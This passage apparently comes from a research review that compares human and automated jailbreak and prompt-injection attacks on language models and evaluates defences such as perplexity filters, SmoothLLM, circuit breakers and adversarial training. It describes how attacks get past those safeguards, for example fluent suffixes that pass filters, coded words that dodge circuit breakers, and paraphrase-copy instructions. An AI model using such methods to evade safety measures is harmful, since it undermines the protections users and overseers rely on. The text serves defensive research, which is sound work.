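Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the reply from 1 to 5 for specificity and for convincingness, and each rating is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply with the lowest rating on both.

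Souly and colleagues compared several automated judges, including StrongREJECT, with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that only checked for refusal phrases scored replies 0.48 too high on average. It also tended to rank the jailbreak methods in the wrong order. StrongREJECT and HarmBench's judge scored replies only about 0.01 too high. Much of the exaggeration in early papers therefore came from crude judges, and a good judge could remove it, at least for the attacks in this test.

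Some answers were also useless because the jailbreaks made the models less capable. To separate ability from willingness, Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. Neither model had any reason to refuse. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other tests tended to lower both GPT-4o's exam scores and the quality of Dolphin's answers.

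Jailbreaks have come to reduce models' capabilities less as models have improved. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology. The average jailbreak reduced accuracy by 33.1% of its normal level for Claude Haiku 4.5, but by only 7.7% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort. One reason is that stronger models are better at decoding the ciphers that many of these jailbreaks use.

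These results are limited because all the models came from Anthropic, the questions were harmless, and the researchers reported the best of ten ways of asking each question. Performance fell more on tasks that required more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% of its performance. Even so, evaluators can no longer assume that jailbreaking a strong model makes its answers much worse.

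Attacks with equal success rates can therefore differ in how dangerous they are, and either kind may be the more dangerous. GCG suffixes barely reduced the Claude models' performance, while complicated ciphers, most of them devised by people, substantially reduced the performance of weaker models. The evidence on LLM-driven attacks is mixed. PAIR was among the most effective methods on StrongREJECT, but *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić et al., 2025) found that rewriting attacks such as PAIR could reduce a model's performance on other tasks by more than 90%.

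### Human and automated attacks under the same rule

In comparisons between people and algorithms, the two sides usually differ in several of these respects at once. In the Scale AI experiment, the human side had more testers, turns and temperatures to try, while GCG's finished prompt received one reply. Some of these advantages can be estimated.

The simplest difference in counting is the number of people. On the defence called RR, up to three testers together broke 51.7% of requests. If three people had worked independently on every request, one person alone would have broken at least 21.5% on average, since 1 − (1 − 0.215)³ is about 0.517. The true figure is probably higher, because a request needed only one tester if the first succeeded. Even 21.5% is well above the 8.3% for six automated attacks combined, so using multiple testers explains only part of the gap.

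Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on 100 HarmBench requests and compared its success rate from one reply with its rate from 50 replies to the same final prompt. The rate rose from 37% to 79% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 4% to 52% on a version of Llama 2 7B trained to recover after it has begun to comply. An automated judge scored the replies, so false positives may account for some of the increase. But testing only one reply would have made both models look much safer than they were.

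Against the RR defence, however, giving GCG 50 chances per request raised its success rate only from 2% to 11%, so limiting it to a single reply was not the main reason people did so much better there.

The number of replies each attack is allowed can also affect whether a hand-written attack beats an automated one. Nguyen and colleagues compared a fixed science-fiction script with an automated attack that has the target model rewrite each request. On Vicuna 7B, rewriting won by 64% to 32% when it was allowed up to 25 replies and the script was allowed one. When each was allowed up to five, the script won by 66% to 16%. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

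This kind of adjustment can't account for differences in time and access. The two rates describe different attackers, so both can be correct, and a gap between them is not by itself evidence that either test failed.

### Whether conversation is just more attempts

Each turn of a conversation gives the attacker another chance to succeed, so some of the apparent power of multi-turn attacks might come from repetition rather than from the attacker's growing skill or the influence of the model's earlier answers.

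Beyer and colleagues found some evidence for this in automated attacks that revise their prompts. They suspected that attacks such as PAIR often succeed because they collect a reply at every step, so they compared later prompts with the first one, using the same number of replies for each. Of five attacks, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better prompts as they went on. This is indirect evidence about multi-turn attacks, because PAIR doesn't hold a continuous conversation, but Beyer and colleagues note that Yang and colleagues reported similar findings in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025).

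*AutoAdv* (2025) illustrates how hard it is to separate the effect of steering a conversation from the effect of making more attempts. Its automated attack succeeded 35% of the time in one turn and 86% of the time in five, which the paper attributes to gradual steering and learning from the model's replies. Five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed 88% of the time, so repetition alone could account for the increase. But this assumes that every request is equally difficult. If some are much harder than others, five attempts would succeed less often, and steering probably contributed. Giving the single-turn attack five tries at each request would help separate the two effects.

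*MT-JailBench* put five automated multi-turn attacks under the same limits, which allowed them to exchange no more than ten messages with the target. The original versions could exchange up to 50. ActorBreaker, which can start again with a different cast of characters, had a success rate 20 to 36 percentage points lower under the limits, depending on the model. The success rate of Crescendo, which moves gradually from harmless questions towards the harmful goal, changed by no more than about five points.

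The benchmark also tested a stricter rule that counted an attack as successful only if three judges all agreed. With both restrictions in place, Crescendo rose from fourth to first among the five attacks on GPT-4o, with a success rate of 67.3%. The success rate of another attack, Foot-In-The-Door, fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, almost entirely because of the stricter judging. The original figures had reflected large budgets and lenient judges as well as the quality of the attacks.

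Crescendo's steady performance is evidence that a good conversational attack doesn't succeed only by making many attempts. *MultiBreak* also supports this, since it found an advantage for conversations when conversations and single prompts got one attempt each. However, one attempt at a conversation still includes several replies, so this result does not fully separate the effect of steering the model from the effect of repeated tries.

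### Differences that counting doesn't explain

Some of the largest disagreements remain even when success is counted the same way. HarmBench used the same requests and the same judge for every attack, yet GCG did much better than the LLM-driven attack TAP on Llama 2 7B Chat and much worse on R2D2, the model trained against GCG. Any advantage TAP gained from extra attempts was available on both models. Judge errors could produce this reversal only if they were very large and favoured opposite attacks on the two models.

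The gap on Llama 2 between GCG, at 32.5%, and stock human prompts, at an average of 0.8% per script, is also hard to explain by how success is counted. The share of requests that at least one script could break can't exceed the number of scripts multiplied by 0.8%. Matching GCG would therefore have taken about 40 scripts per request, even if no two scripts worked on the same request.

Repeated attempts can reverse rankings of defences. Beyer and colleagues found that with one reply per request, GCG's success rate was 20% on Gemma 3 1B and 37% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies per request, it was 87% on Gemma and 79% on Llama. Gemma usually refused, but for many different requests it had a small chance of complying.

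Something similar might help explain why the defences LAT and RR looked about equally safe under GCG, while human testers broke LAT far more often than RR. The testers had many chances per request, and LAT may fail occasionally on more requests than RR. But that would still be a real weakness in LAT that a persistent user could exploit.

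## Defences that stop one kind of attack and miss the other

A low attack success rate alone doesn't show whether a model recognises harmful requests in almost any form or has a defence that happens to block the attack in the test. People who distrust automated tests suspect a narrow defence whenever a model resists GCG, as do people who distrust manual tests when it resists familiar role-play scripts. Knowing how each defence works helps settle which suspicion is justified.

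### Perplexity filters

The simplest defence against GCG relies on how strange its suffixes look. A filter calculates the perplexity of each incoming prompt, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text, and blocks any prompt above a threshold. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gives the formula for a text of n tokens:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

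Here p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10. Fluent prose has low perplexity because most words are easy to predict from the earlier ones. GCG picks tokens only for their effect on the target's reply, so they need not be predictable.

In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a median perplexity of 126 for ordinary user prompts and an average of 287,884 for GCG suffixes computed on Vicuna 7B. Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of 32,000, about a ninth of the suffixes' average.

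In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a perplexity filter on five small open models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their dataset, so by design it let all of those through. The filter caught every GCG prompt on four models and 99% on the fifth. A stricter version, which checked the text ten tokens at a time, caught them all. The first version also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the stricter one 8.9%, too many for a service to discard.

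Jain and colleagues then tried to beat their own filter by adding a penalty for high perplexity to GCG's loss, but GCG could not easily make a suffix both effective and readable. With a modest penalty, almost all 20-token suffixes passed the basic filter, but only 20% passed the stricter one. A larger penalty made the attack useless. Ten-token suffixes had a higher success rate, 52%, but only 32% of them passed the stricter filter.

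A month later, Zhu and colleagues published a search that could. Their attack, AutoDAN, shares its name with a different attack in HarmBench that recombines hand-written jailbreaks. Zhu's AutoDAN writes a suffix from left to right, choosing each token both for its effect on the target's reply and for how naturally it continues the text. The search uses the only sensible continuation where grammar allows just one, and picks a word that helps the attack where many would fit.

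The table shows their results on Vicuna 7B for requests not used in the search. With its threshold set at 884, the filter blocked 10% of ordinary prompts.

| Attack | Perplexity of suffix | Success without filter (%) | Success with filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4 | 0 |
| GCG with a perplexity penalty | 1,143 | 86.9 | 21.1 |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

A keyword judge produced these figures, and in a manual check it overstated success on Vicuna by about 10%. That error is far too small to affect the conclusion, because the filter would have had to block more than 90% of ordinary prompts to bring AutoDAN's success rate below 60%.

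AutoDAN's suffixes often resembled hand-written jailbreaks, although the search had no human examples to copy. Some moved the request into a fictional setting or another language, and others demanded a particular format. A perplexity filter therefore can't reliably tell automated attacks from human ones, because it only separates readable text from unreadable text.

An attacker can also lower a prompt's perplexity without a better search. Kim and colleagues did so by adding copies of an ordinary paragraph. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, reports that repeating the malicious text brought its perplexity below the average for harmless documents.

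Some unreadable text still gets past filters. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a filter that flagged 1% of harmless text. They used beam search to build strings of mostly meaningless tokens meant to make Gemini 2.0 leak a user's private data. With the filter in place, the best string still succeeded 97.8% of the time. In earlier tests on Gemini 1.5, similar filters had detected 68% to 90% of such strings, but an attacker needs only one that passes.

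### Randomly changing the prompt

Suffixes also often stop working when a few of their characters change. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that replacing 10% of a suffix's characters at random cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. Their defence makes several copies of the whole prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A judge checks whether more than half of the replies are harmful, and the system returns a reply from the majority.

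Voting makes the defence much stronger against an attack that small changes usually break, but can make it weaker against one that usually survives them. If the system makes ten copies of a prompt and a suffix has a 20% chance of surviving the changes in each, the chance of getting the six or more harmful replies it needs is only 0.6%. A readable jailbreak is more likely to survive, because a language model, like a person, can still understand a sentence with a few wrong letters. If its chance of surviving in each copy is 80%, its chance of getting at least six harmful replies is about 97%.

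The results broadly fit this explanation. SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to below 1%, but on Vicuna and GPT-4 it only halved the success rate of PAIR, the LLM-driven attack. On GPT-3.5 it cut PAIR's rate by a factor of 29, so some readable prompts are fragile too. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes SmoothLLM's protection against PAIR as moderate and criticises the drop in normal performance. In one of Robey and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM lowered Llama 2's accuracy on common-sense questions from 76.7% to 70.3%.

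Robey and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM against an adaptive version of GCG. The search can't compute gradients through random character changes, so they optimized suffixes against a similar system that blended tokens instead, then used those suffixes against SmoothLLM. These worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is better evidence of resistance than a standard GCG test, though suffixes built for a substitute system may not be the strongest possible attack on SmoothLLM.

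Paraphrasing the input works on the same principle, because a second model is unlikely to reproduce a nonsense string exactly. Shi and colleagues tested it against prompt injection. On the undefended model, beam search succeeded 98.6% of the time and TAP, which writes readable text, succeeded 100% of the time. When they reran the attacks on the same task with paraphrasing in place, beam search succeeded 4.8% of the time and TAP 95.2%.

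But even an unreadable suffix can survive paraphrasing if the attacker knows about the defence. Kim and colleagues added an instruction for the paraphrasing model to copy the suffix unchanged. In their test with the forbidden word "purple", paraphrasing had stopped at least 99.6% of GCG attacks on all three models, but it stopped between 10.2% and 37.5% of attacks with the added instruction.

Researchers still test new attacks against these defences. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026), for example, tested its attack against a perplexity filter and SmoothLLM.

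### Training a model against GCG

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training so that it learns to resist them. It is a standard defence for image classifiers, where an attack takes only a few gradient computations. Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier, so a developer can't run a full GCG search for every training example.

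Mazeika and colleagues reduced this computation in R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). They kept a pool of suffixes and improved them with a few steps of GCG at a time during training, so the suffixes stayed adapted to the model's latest weights. The training made the model more likely to refuse and less likely to begin with the agreeable opening that GCG optimizes for. It also included ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

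On HarmBench, GCG's success rate against R2D2 was 5.5%, about a twelfth of its rate against Vicuna 7B, which had no adversarial training. But overall, R2D2 was no more resistant than Vicuna to the LLM-driven attacks PAIR and TAP. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only a rough measure of what R2D2's adversarial training achieved.

R2D2 also complied with 14.2% of plain requests, so adding a GCG suffix made it *less* likely to comply. The model most likely learned to treat suffix-like text as a warning sign, which helps against GCG but doesn't help it recognise a harmful request in ordinary prose.

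The 5.5% may also understate R2D2's weakness to suffixes. Kim and colleagues trained models on a fixed set of suffixes, and a longer search with longer suffixes broke them again. The suffixes used to train R2D2 kept changing, so it may resist such a search better, but HarmBench's standard 20-token search can't show whether it does.

### Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

The defences RR and LAT change how the model represents harmful content, and are designed to work without depending on any particular attack. RR, or representation rerouting, trains the model so that its activations on harmful text move in a direction unrelated to their original one, while its activations on harmless text stay close to the original. If a reply starts to become harmful, the model becomes incoherent and often produces gibberish. A suffix that forces an agreeable opening may therefore fail, because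 the defence can still disrupt the rest of the reply.

In latent adversarial training (LAT), an algorithm looks for small changes to the model's activations that would make the model comply with harmful requests, and the model learns to behave safely despite them. The algorithm doesn't need to find text that would cause those changes, so it avoids GCG's slow search through tokens.

Neither RR nor LAT trains on GCG suffixes, and both also protect against PAIR, which succeeded on only 5.4% of requests against RR and 5.8% against LAT in the Scale AI experiment. GCG's low success rates against them are therefore not just the result of fitting a defence to the test, as they largely are for R2D2.

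In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested circuit breakers with far more suffixes. They trained a language model on successful GCG suffixes so that it could write new ones in seconds, then tried 200 on each request. At least one worked on 95 of 100 requests to the ordinary Llama 2 7B Chat. After they added circuit breakers to the same model, none worked on any request.

They then tried 520 requests, including many they had used to train the suffix generator, and broke 10 of the 520. Roughly 104,000 attempts produced 65 successful suffixes. Kumar and colleagues suspect that these suffixes put the model into internal states that the circuit-breaker training had not covered. The generator had learned from the undefended model, so this was not an adaptive attack. Geisler and colleagues' improved search, which worked directly against RR, did considerably better. Even so, the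 fall from 95 broken requests to none shows that circuit breakers stop many suffixes that would otherwise work.

People got past both defences on more than half of the requests. Li and colleagues published the testers' comments, which help explain how. The words that made RR produce gibberish could also appear in its own replies. One tester reported that even a general question about what doctors do could end in gibberish once the answer mentioned disease. Testers therefore had to persuade the model to cooperate and also keep the trigger words out of its answer.

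One tester solved this problem by asking for simple definitions to find out which words caused gibberish, then starting a new conversation and introducing harmless substitutes for them. The model could then reason about the same subject under its new name. RR's training may not have covered the activations that this coded language produced, much as Kumar and colleagues suspect for their suffixes. GCG, in contrast, leaves the wording of the request unchanged and aims for a reply that opens by repeating it, so the trigger words stay in both the request and the reply.

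Testers recalled no gibberish from the LAT model, but it would cut off a harmful reply partway and then refuse even harmless questions. One tester got around this by asking for an article or social media post in one style and then having the model change the style. One tester found the LAT model harder to break than most models, while another thought it only marginally harder than ordinary Llama 3.

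The study can't settle that disagreement because it has no human success rate for Llama 3 without a defence. RR and LAT might have prevented many human jailbreaks or hardly any. The high human success rates show that these defences left serious weaknesses, but they don't show that the defences were useless against people.

### Training on hand-written jailbreaks

Developers can also train a model to refuse jailbreaks that people have written. WildTeaming, a 2024 project by Jiang and colleagues, did this on a large scale. It extracted tactics from real users' conversations with chatbots, combined them into new prompts and used those as training data. These examples are much more varied than a list of famous scripts, but they are all in natural language.

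Kumar and colleagues argue that safety training generally has this limitation. They say developers collect many kinds of undesirable behaviour in natural language but pay little attention to gibberish, partly because people can't write effective gibberish by hand. If they are right, training on human jailbreaks should protect a model less well against suffixes than against other human jailbreaks.

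Results for Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta retrained after several rounds of human attacks, are consistent with this. On HarmBench, stock human-written jailbreaks succeeded against it about a fiftieth as often as against Vicuna, while GCG succeeded about half as often. The protection seems to have carried over only partly to suffixes. Again, the two models differ in other ways besides this training.

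The evidence from GPT-4o, a commercial model, is weaker. More than 100 outside experts had tested it for OpenAI. Kumar and colleagues then tried suffixes from their generator, this time trained on attacks against open models. With 200 tries per request, the suffixes worked on 18% of 50 requests, compared with 12% for the older GPT-4. The difference is only three requests, too few to show that GPT-4o was more vulnerable, but the expert testing had not removed the weakness. A rival automated method that aims for readable suffixes succeeded on only 4%.

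The "purple" experiment allows more control, though it concerns a forbidden word rather than real jailbreaks. Kim and colleagues trained some models only on readable questions. These models resisted new readable questions but hardly any with a GCG suffix from a longer search, and adding more training questions didn't fix this.

### When a defence only defeats the test

A defence improves safety if an attacker who knows about it has to work much harder or succeeds on fewer requests. If a simple change to the attack restores the old success rate, the defence only blocks the attack used in the test. This is mostly true of a perplexity filter, since an attacker can get past it with some padding. Circuit breakers and SmoothLLM offer more protection, because suffixes that work on an undefended model rarely work on a defended one, and the adaptive attack on SmoothLLM did no better.

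Rerunning an attack against the defended model can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Shi and colleagues compared strings computed on the undefended Gemini 2.0 with strings computed while each defence was running, which is called an adaptive attack. The adaptive attack did at least as well in 16 of 24 comparisons. It did worse in the other eight, and they suspect this is because some defences give the search a poor signal to follow without removing the weakness. With the perplexity filter in place, TAP's adaptive attack succeeded 62.4% of the time, while text it had written for the undefended model succeeded 99.8% of the time. A tester who ran only the adaptive attack would have concluded that the filter stops more than a third of TAP's attacks, and missed that the stronger ones almost always succeed.

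R2D2 probably resists suffixes better than most models of its size, so the gap between GCG's 5.5% success rate against it and TAP's rate of about 61% reflects a real difference in vulnerability. But an attacker can choose which method to use, and R2D2's resistance to GCG doesn't protect it against TAP.

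## Whether stronger automated attackers remove the difference

In the Scale AI experiment, people broke a circuit-breaker defence on about half the requests, far more than six automated attacks combined. People may have found jailbreaks that no algorithm can find, or the algorithms in that test may have been weak. Later results favour the second explanation, at least for this defence. Best-of-N roughly matched the human rate, and in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that an attacker they had trained with reinforcement learning reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench requests.

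These tests differed in their requests, judges and budgets, so the figures don't measure how fast automated attacks improved. But if an automated attacker can succeed on every request, the human successes against circuit breakers are no longer evidence of a weakness that only people can find.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. For most of these, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, using tests that Nasr and colleagues considered too easy.

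All of their own attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes inputs, scores the results, and uses the most promising inputs to improve the next round. They ran this loop with gradients, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, and people. For each defence, they tried only the attacks they expected to work best.

In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes an input, receives the defended model's reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It runs 32 of these sessions for each request, or at least 160 attempts, and training then adjusts its weights to favour whatever scored well. Nasr and colleagues used an attacker model with no safety training and gave it the part of each paper that explains how the defence works. PAIR also revises its prompts after each reply, but it does not train its attacker model.

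The search attack evolves a pool of inputs without changing the attacker's weights. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model set to its maximum amount of thinking, writes the inputs. In each round it receives some earlier attempts with their results and writes eight new ones. A second model rates them from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied set of the best. The search could send up to 800 queries per scenario.

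The table shows the highest automated success rate for each defence. The search figures are for attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98 |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Search | 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Search | 95 |
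| Circuit breakers | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| StruQ | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Search | 96 |
| Protect AI | Filter | Search | 90 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Search | 94 |
| PIGuard | Filter | Search | 71 |
| Model Armor | Filter | Search | 90 |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test | Reinforcement learning | over 80 |
| MELON | Hidden test | Search | 89 |

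The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker wanted it to do, so it isn't quite an attack success rate. GCG also did well where Nasr and colleagues used it, reaching 96% against RPO.

The search was less successful against some other models. On GPT-5 Mini it succeeded 47% of the time with Spotlighting in place and 69% with Prompt Sandwiching. The older kind of automated test still badly understated that model's vulnerability. The benchmark's fixed attack template never worked, even with no defence in place, where the search succeeded 75% of the time.

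An automated attacker can also learn to exploit its scoring rule. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score because language models tend to echo repeated text. Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases, so wrongly counted successes probably don't explain the 100% success rate against circuit breakers. However, the attacker had an advantage over the Scale AI testers because its score depended partly on the probability the model assigned to a harmful reply, which a person in a chat window can't see.

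In these experiments, Nasr and colleagues tested two of the twelve defenses, RPO and circuit breakers, against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injections. They had no people attack RPO or circuit breakers, so their direct comparison of human and automated attacks covers only prompt injection.

### A competition with more than 500 people

To collect human attacks, Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. In each challenge, an AI agent worked on an ordinary task, such as looking up the participants in a calendar event. The competitor wrote text that would appear in the output of one of the agent's tools. The attack succeeded if the text made the agent do something its user hadn't asked for, such as send an email to a stranger.

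Competitors typed their text into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised the text. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. A successful entry earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, which encouraged people to keep shortening an attack after it worked. At least one person beat every challenge.

The search attack had also run on 29 of the scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence.

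| Attacker | Scenarios broken (%) |
|---|---|
| All competitors together | 100 |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75 |
| Search, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69 |
| Two other individuals who tried all 29 | below 69 |

The top row, where people are still well ahead, compares everyone who tried a scenario with a single run of the search. Nasr and colleagues expect more runs to help the search considerably, because its results varied a great deal from run to run. If a new run had a 20% chance of breaking each of the nine scenarios the search missed, ten new runs would be expected to break about eight of them.

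Most of the human lead disappears when the search is compared with one person at a time, which removes the advantage of numbers. The best person broke about two more scenarios than the search. With 29 scenarios, the margin of error on the search's rate is about 17 percentage points either way, so that lead could easily be chance. That person was also the best of just three, and they could spend more effort on some scenarios than others.

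People's one clear advantage was that, as a group, they found their first successes with fewer queries than the search did. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that running more searches in parallel would use the remaining queries better than continuing the same one.

### Success per submission and success per scenario

The same competition can make people look like very poor attackers if each submission is counted separately. Nasr and colleagues also calculated the share of individual submissions that succeeded, and on defended models it was below 5% in 18 of 30 cases. The table gives some examples.

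| Defence and target model | Without the defence (%) | With the defence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MELON, Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking | 11.1 | 0.4 |
| Prompt Sandwiching, GPT-5 mini (low effort) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| PromptGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3 | 23.8 |
| Protect AI, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking | 12.8 | 32.5 |
| Spotlighting, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8 | 43.7 |

The 0.4% for MELON is the chance that one human submission works, while the search's 69% is the chance that at least one of up to 800 queries works, so the gap between them doesn't show that automation is far better than people. The search's success rate per query is also low. Against GPT-5 Mini with MELON, its successful runs typically needed 110 queries to find a working attack, which is a success rate of about 0.9% up to that point.

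The submission rates are also a poor measure of how well the defences work. In 17 of the 30 comparisons, people succeeded *more* often with the defence in place. Different people may have entered the two versions of a challenge, or some competitors may have reused text that had already worked. Either explanation is more likely than the defences helping the attackers. The scoring complicates the rates further, because a competitor who has beaten a challenge may submit dozens of shorter versions, some of which fail.

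A few of the submission rates are 0.0%, although Nasr and colleagues say that competitors beat every challenge. Rounding or a difference in the rules could explain this. The competition required the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the paper's main results count only the attacker's task.

### Automated attackers that hold conversations

Newer automated attacks can hold a conversation and adapt to the model's replies, unlike those in the Scale AI experiment. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) had the language model DeepSeek V3.2 run three multi-turn attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek decided at each point whether to continue, change direction or go back.

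A model's refusal stays in the conversation and makes further refusals more likely. A person can avoid this by opening a new chat. Dou and Yang's system can delete the failed exchange and continue from the point before it. With this control, the X-Teaming attack succeeded on 76.0% of 200 HarmBench requests, up from 65.0% for its original version. The new system succeeded on 47 requests that the original had missed, and in 36 of those it had deleted at least one exchange.

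Crescendo, another of the three attacks, reached 91.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. That is higher than any human rate in the Scale AI experiment, but the two aren't comparable, because Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024 that had no added defence and no human attackers in this study. Dou and Yang also used a different judging prompt for Crescendo than for the other attacks.

The success of conversational attacks can depend on whether the target model can use tools. With tools, Crescendo's success rate fell to 78.0% and X-Teaming's to 55.5%, while that of a third attack, ActorAttack, rose from 51.0% to 56.0%. Dou and Yang think tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming depend on.

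### Adapting or just trying again

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested whether revising a prompt works better than starting over. They were evaluating small classifiers that use a model's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed classifiers of this kind with Gemini.

Kramár and colleagues tested an automated attacker that made up to ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. After each attempt, it received feedback on whether the prompt had got past the monitor and whether the reply was harmful. They repeated the procedure 20 times per request, then used the success rate of the first attempts to calculate how often the attacker would have succeeded if it had started afresh each time.

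Starting afresh was better than adaptation at every number of attempts above one. The comparison slightly disadvantaged starting afresh, since estimating a small chance of success from 20 tries tends to understate how often many tries would succeed. Adaptation gained a negligible lead only when the attacker was shown examples of successes and failures from other runs. Kramár and colleagues dropped the extra steps and used a single rewrite of each request.

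By contrast, the reinforcement-learning attacker that Nasr and colleagues used improved greatly with practice. Its early attempts against Data Sentinel failed almost completely, but it then found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack. But that attacker's weights changed during training, whereas the one in the Gemini study could only read a record of its failures. Such a record may teach a model much less than it would teach an experienced person. The Gemini study had no human attackers, so it doesn't show whether people would have gained more from the same ten attempts.

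### What makes an automated attacker stronger

If better language models made much better attackers, the human lead might disappear without anyone designing new attacks. There is little direct evidence on this. Nasr and colleagues used a strong reasoning model to write their search attacks, and Dou and Yang used a recent general model, but neither team repeated the experiment with a weaker model for comparison.

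Other experiments improved an attacker without replacing its underlying model. In the Gemini study, an automated search for better instructions raised the attacker's first-attempt success rate from 20% to 26%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RedEvoAgent*, gave an attacking model seven jailbreak tools, including GCG, role play and rephrasing. Their system measured how well each tool worked alone, then wrote a short guide to choosing among them. It kept only revisions to the guide that led to more successes on a separate set of cases.

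Zhang and colleagues tested the resulting attacker against models running inside coding agents such as Claude Code, where it did better than the fixed attacks and the other tool-choosing attackers they tried. The guide also helped other attacking models. So an attacker's effectiveness depends at least partly on knowledge of which technique suits which target, and software can collect and share that knowledge.

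Automated attackers still get their techniques largely from people. Nasr and colleagues found encodings, unusual formats, other languages and fake system messages among the attacks their search produced, but no completely new strategy. An automated attacker that only recombines known tricks could match people on today's defences but do worse than them against a defence that blocks all of those tricks at once.

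### Experts against random search in July 2026

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent comparison on leading commercial models. The researchers assembled 67 jailbreak components, such as role-play settings, encodings and fixed follow-up questions. A computer combined components at random to build 1,000 jailbreaks, and experts chose the combinations for another 500.

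A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, which covered cyberattacks and several kinds of weapon.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random | Universal among 500 expert-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

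An expert's combination was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both sides used the same components, so the difference must come from how the experts combined them. The experts mostly used a few effective components, while the random search often tried ones that did nothing or made the attack worse.

Timm and colleagues conclude, however, that the experts exploited the same weaknesses as random search, only more effectively. Across the ten combinations of vulnerable model and subject area, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, so both did best on nearly the same combinations. An evaluator with only the random search results would have ranked the combinations almost correctly but greatly underestimated how easily a knowledgeable attacker could succeed.

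But random search is a very weak baseline because it doesn't use earlier results to guide later attempts. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out every attack that adapts to its target, including GCG. A program that measured each component and then favoured the effective ones, as Zhang and colleagues' system does with its tools, might close much of the gap. The experiment therefore shows that expertise helps, but not that only people can supply it.

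The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also do not rule out undiscovered jailbreaks. The components can form more than 100 million valid combinations. If the random sample was representative, finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 combinations is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or roughly 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

### Where developers and governments still rely on people

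Anthropic still used people for its most demanding tests at the start of 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of classifiers that monitor conversations with Claude and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Earlier testing had shown that attackers could exploit the previous version by scattering a harmful request through a longer text for the model to reassemble, or by having the model disguise its answer in code words. The new classifiers read each reply together with the prompt, which makes both methods harder.

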